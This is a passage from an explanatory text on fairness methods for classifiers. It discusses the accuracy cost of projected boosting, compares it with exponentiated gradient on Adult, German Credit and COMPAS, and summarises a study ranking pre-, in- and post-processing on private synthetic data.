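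The cost of fairness appears in this proof as a smaller "edge", the amount by which a simple model's accuracy exceeds 50%. If a model has edge γ on the projected weights w, its edge on the original weights q is at least

γ − √( KL(w||q) / 2 ).

This follows from the earlier limit on TV, because a model's accuracy cannot differ between two distributions by more than the TV distance between them.

In practice this limit is very loose. In a run on Adult, the average edge on the projected weights was 0.133 and the calculated cost was 0.326. The theorem about training errors requires the edge to exceed the cost, so it did not apply. The average edge on the original weights was 0.131, so the actual loss was only about 0.002.

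The next table compares the method with exponentiated gradient, an in-processing technique that constrains the model's predictions. The gap is again the percentage-point difference between groups in the share of positive cases the model classifies correctly. On Adult, the uncorrected model had an accuracy of 85.4% and a gap of 18.5 points.

| Dataset | Projected boosting, accuracy | Gap | Exponentiated gradient, accuracy | Gap |
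|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 80.4% | 2.9 | 76.1% | 0.0 |
| German Credit (sex) | 73.5% | 6.3 | 70.0% | 0.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | 66.0% | 16.9 | 58.6% | 5.0 |

Exponentiated gradient's perfect fairness results on Adult and German Credit are probably worthless. Its accuracy and gap were identical in all ten random splits, and its 76.1% accuracy on Adult is the same as a model would get by always predicting a low income, which leaves no gap.

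Projected boosting has a related weakness. With the tolerance used in the table, training on Adult stopped after about five rounds on average instead of 100, because the next simple model was no better than chance on the original weights. A model made of five one-split trees can use very little information about each person. The paper does not report a comparison with ordinary boosting stopped after five rounds, which would show how much of the smaller gap comes from the projection and how much from the cruder model.

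### Comparing the three stages

The largest recent comparison of pre-, in- and post-processing is by Angelozzi and Arcolezi, who applied eight methods to differentially private synthetic data. They used four datasets (one of them simulated), three kinds of classifier and twelve levels of privacy, and tested every model on held-out original records. The pre-processing methods were Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, Learning Fair Representations, and a method that aligns the groups' features.

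Fairness methods at all stages reduced the average gap in favourable predictions by 8.8 percentage points and the gap in recognising positive cases by 11.9 points, compared with synthetic data alone, but increased the average difference in accuracy between the groups by 2 points. Reweighing was the most dependable of the pre-processing methods. Learning Fair Representations almost eliminated the gaps, but it greatly reduced accuracy and sometimes produced data with only one outcome, on which no classifier could train.

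To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined performance and fairness in one score:

√( ½ (1 − performance)² + ½ (gap)² )

Performance is either accuracy or the F1-score, which balances missed positives against false positives. The best post-processing method scored better (lower) than the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons, and better than the best in-processing method in 79.2%. Its average advantage over pre-processing was 0.020, equivalent to eliminating a gap of 11 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy.

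This ranking conflicts with the view in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that in-processing usually gives the best trade-off. Privacy noise may explain the difference, because pre- and in-processing methods learn their corrections from noisy records, whereas post-processing adjusts the finished predictions. In the main experiments, post-processing also had a separate set of original records for calibration, but it still did best when the researchers replaced these with private synthetic ones. The score weights a point of performance and a point of fairness equally, so someone with other priorities might rank the stages differently.

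There is less evidence from real data. The projected boosting experiments compare reweighing with two in-processing methods, but the in-processing results are hard to interpret when models predict the same outcome for everyone. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) argues that pre-processing has lacked standard evaluation tools, and introduces FairPrep, an open framework that measures the fairness and performance of different combinations of datasets, repairs and models.

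A bank's data department that supplies files to a dozen teams would also gain little from post-processing's better results, because the department does not control the teams' models or cut-offs. Before releasing a repaired file, it could train several common types of model on the file and measure each group's approval rate on unaltered data from held-out applicants. It should repeat this at every cut-off the teams might use, since approval rates that are similar across groups at a cut-off of 0.5 can differ at 0.8.
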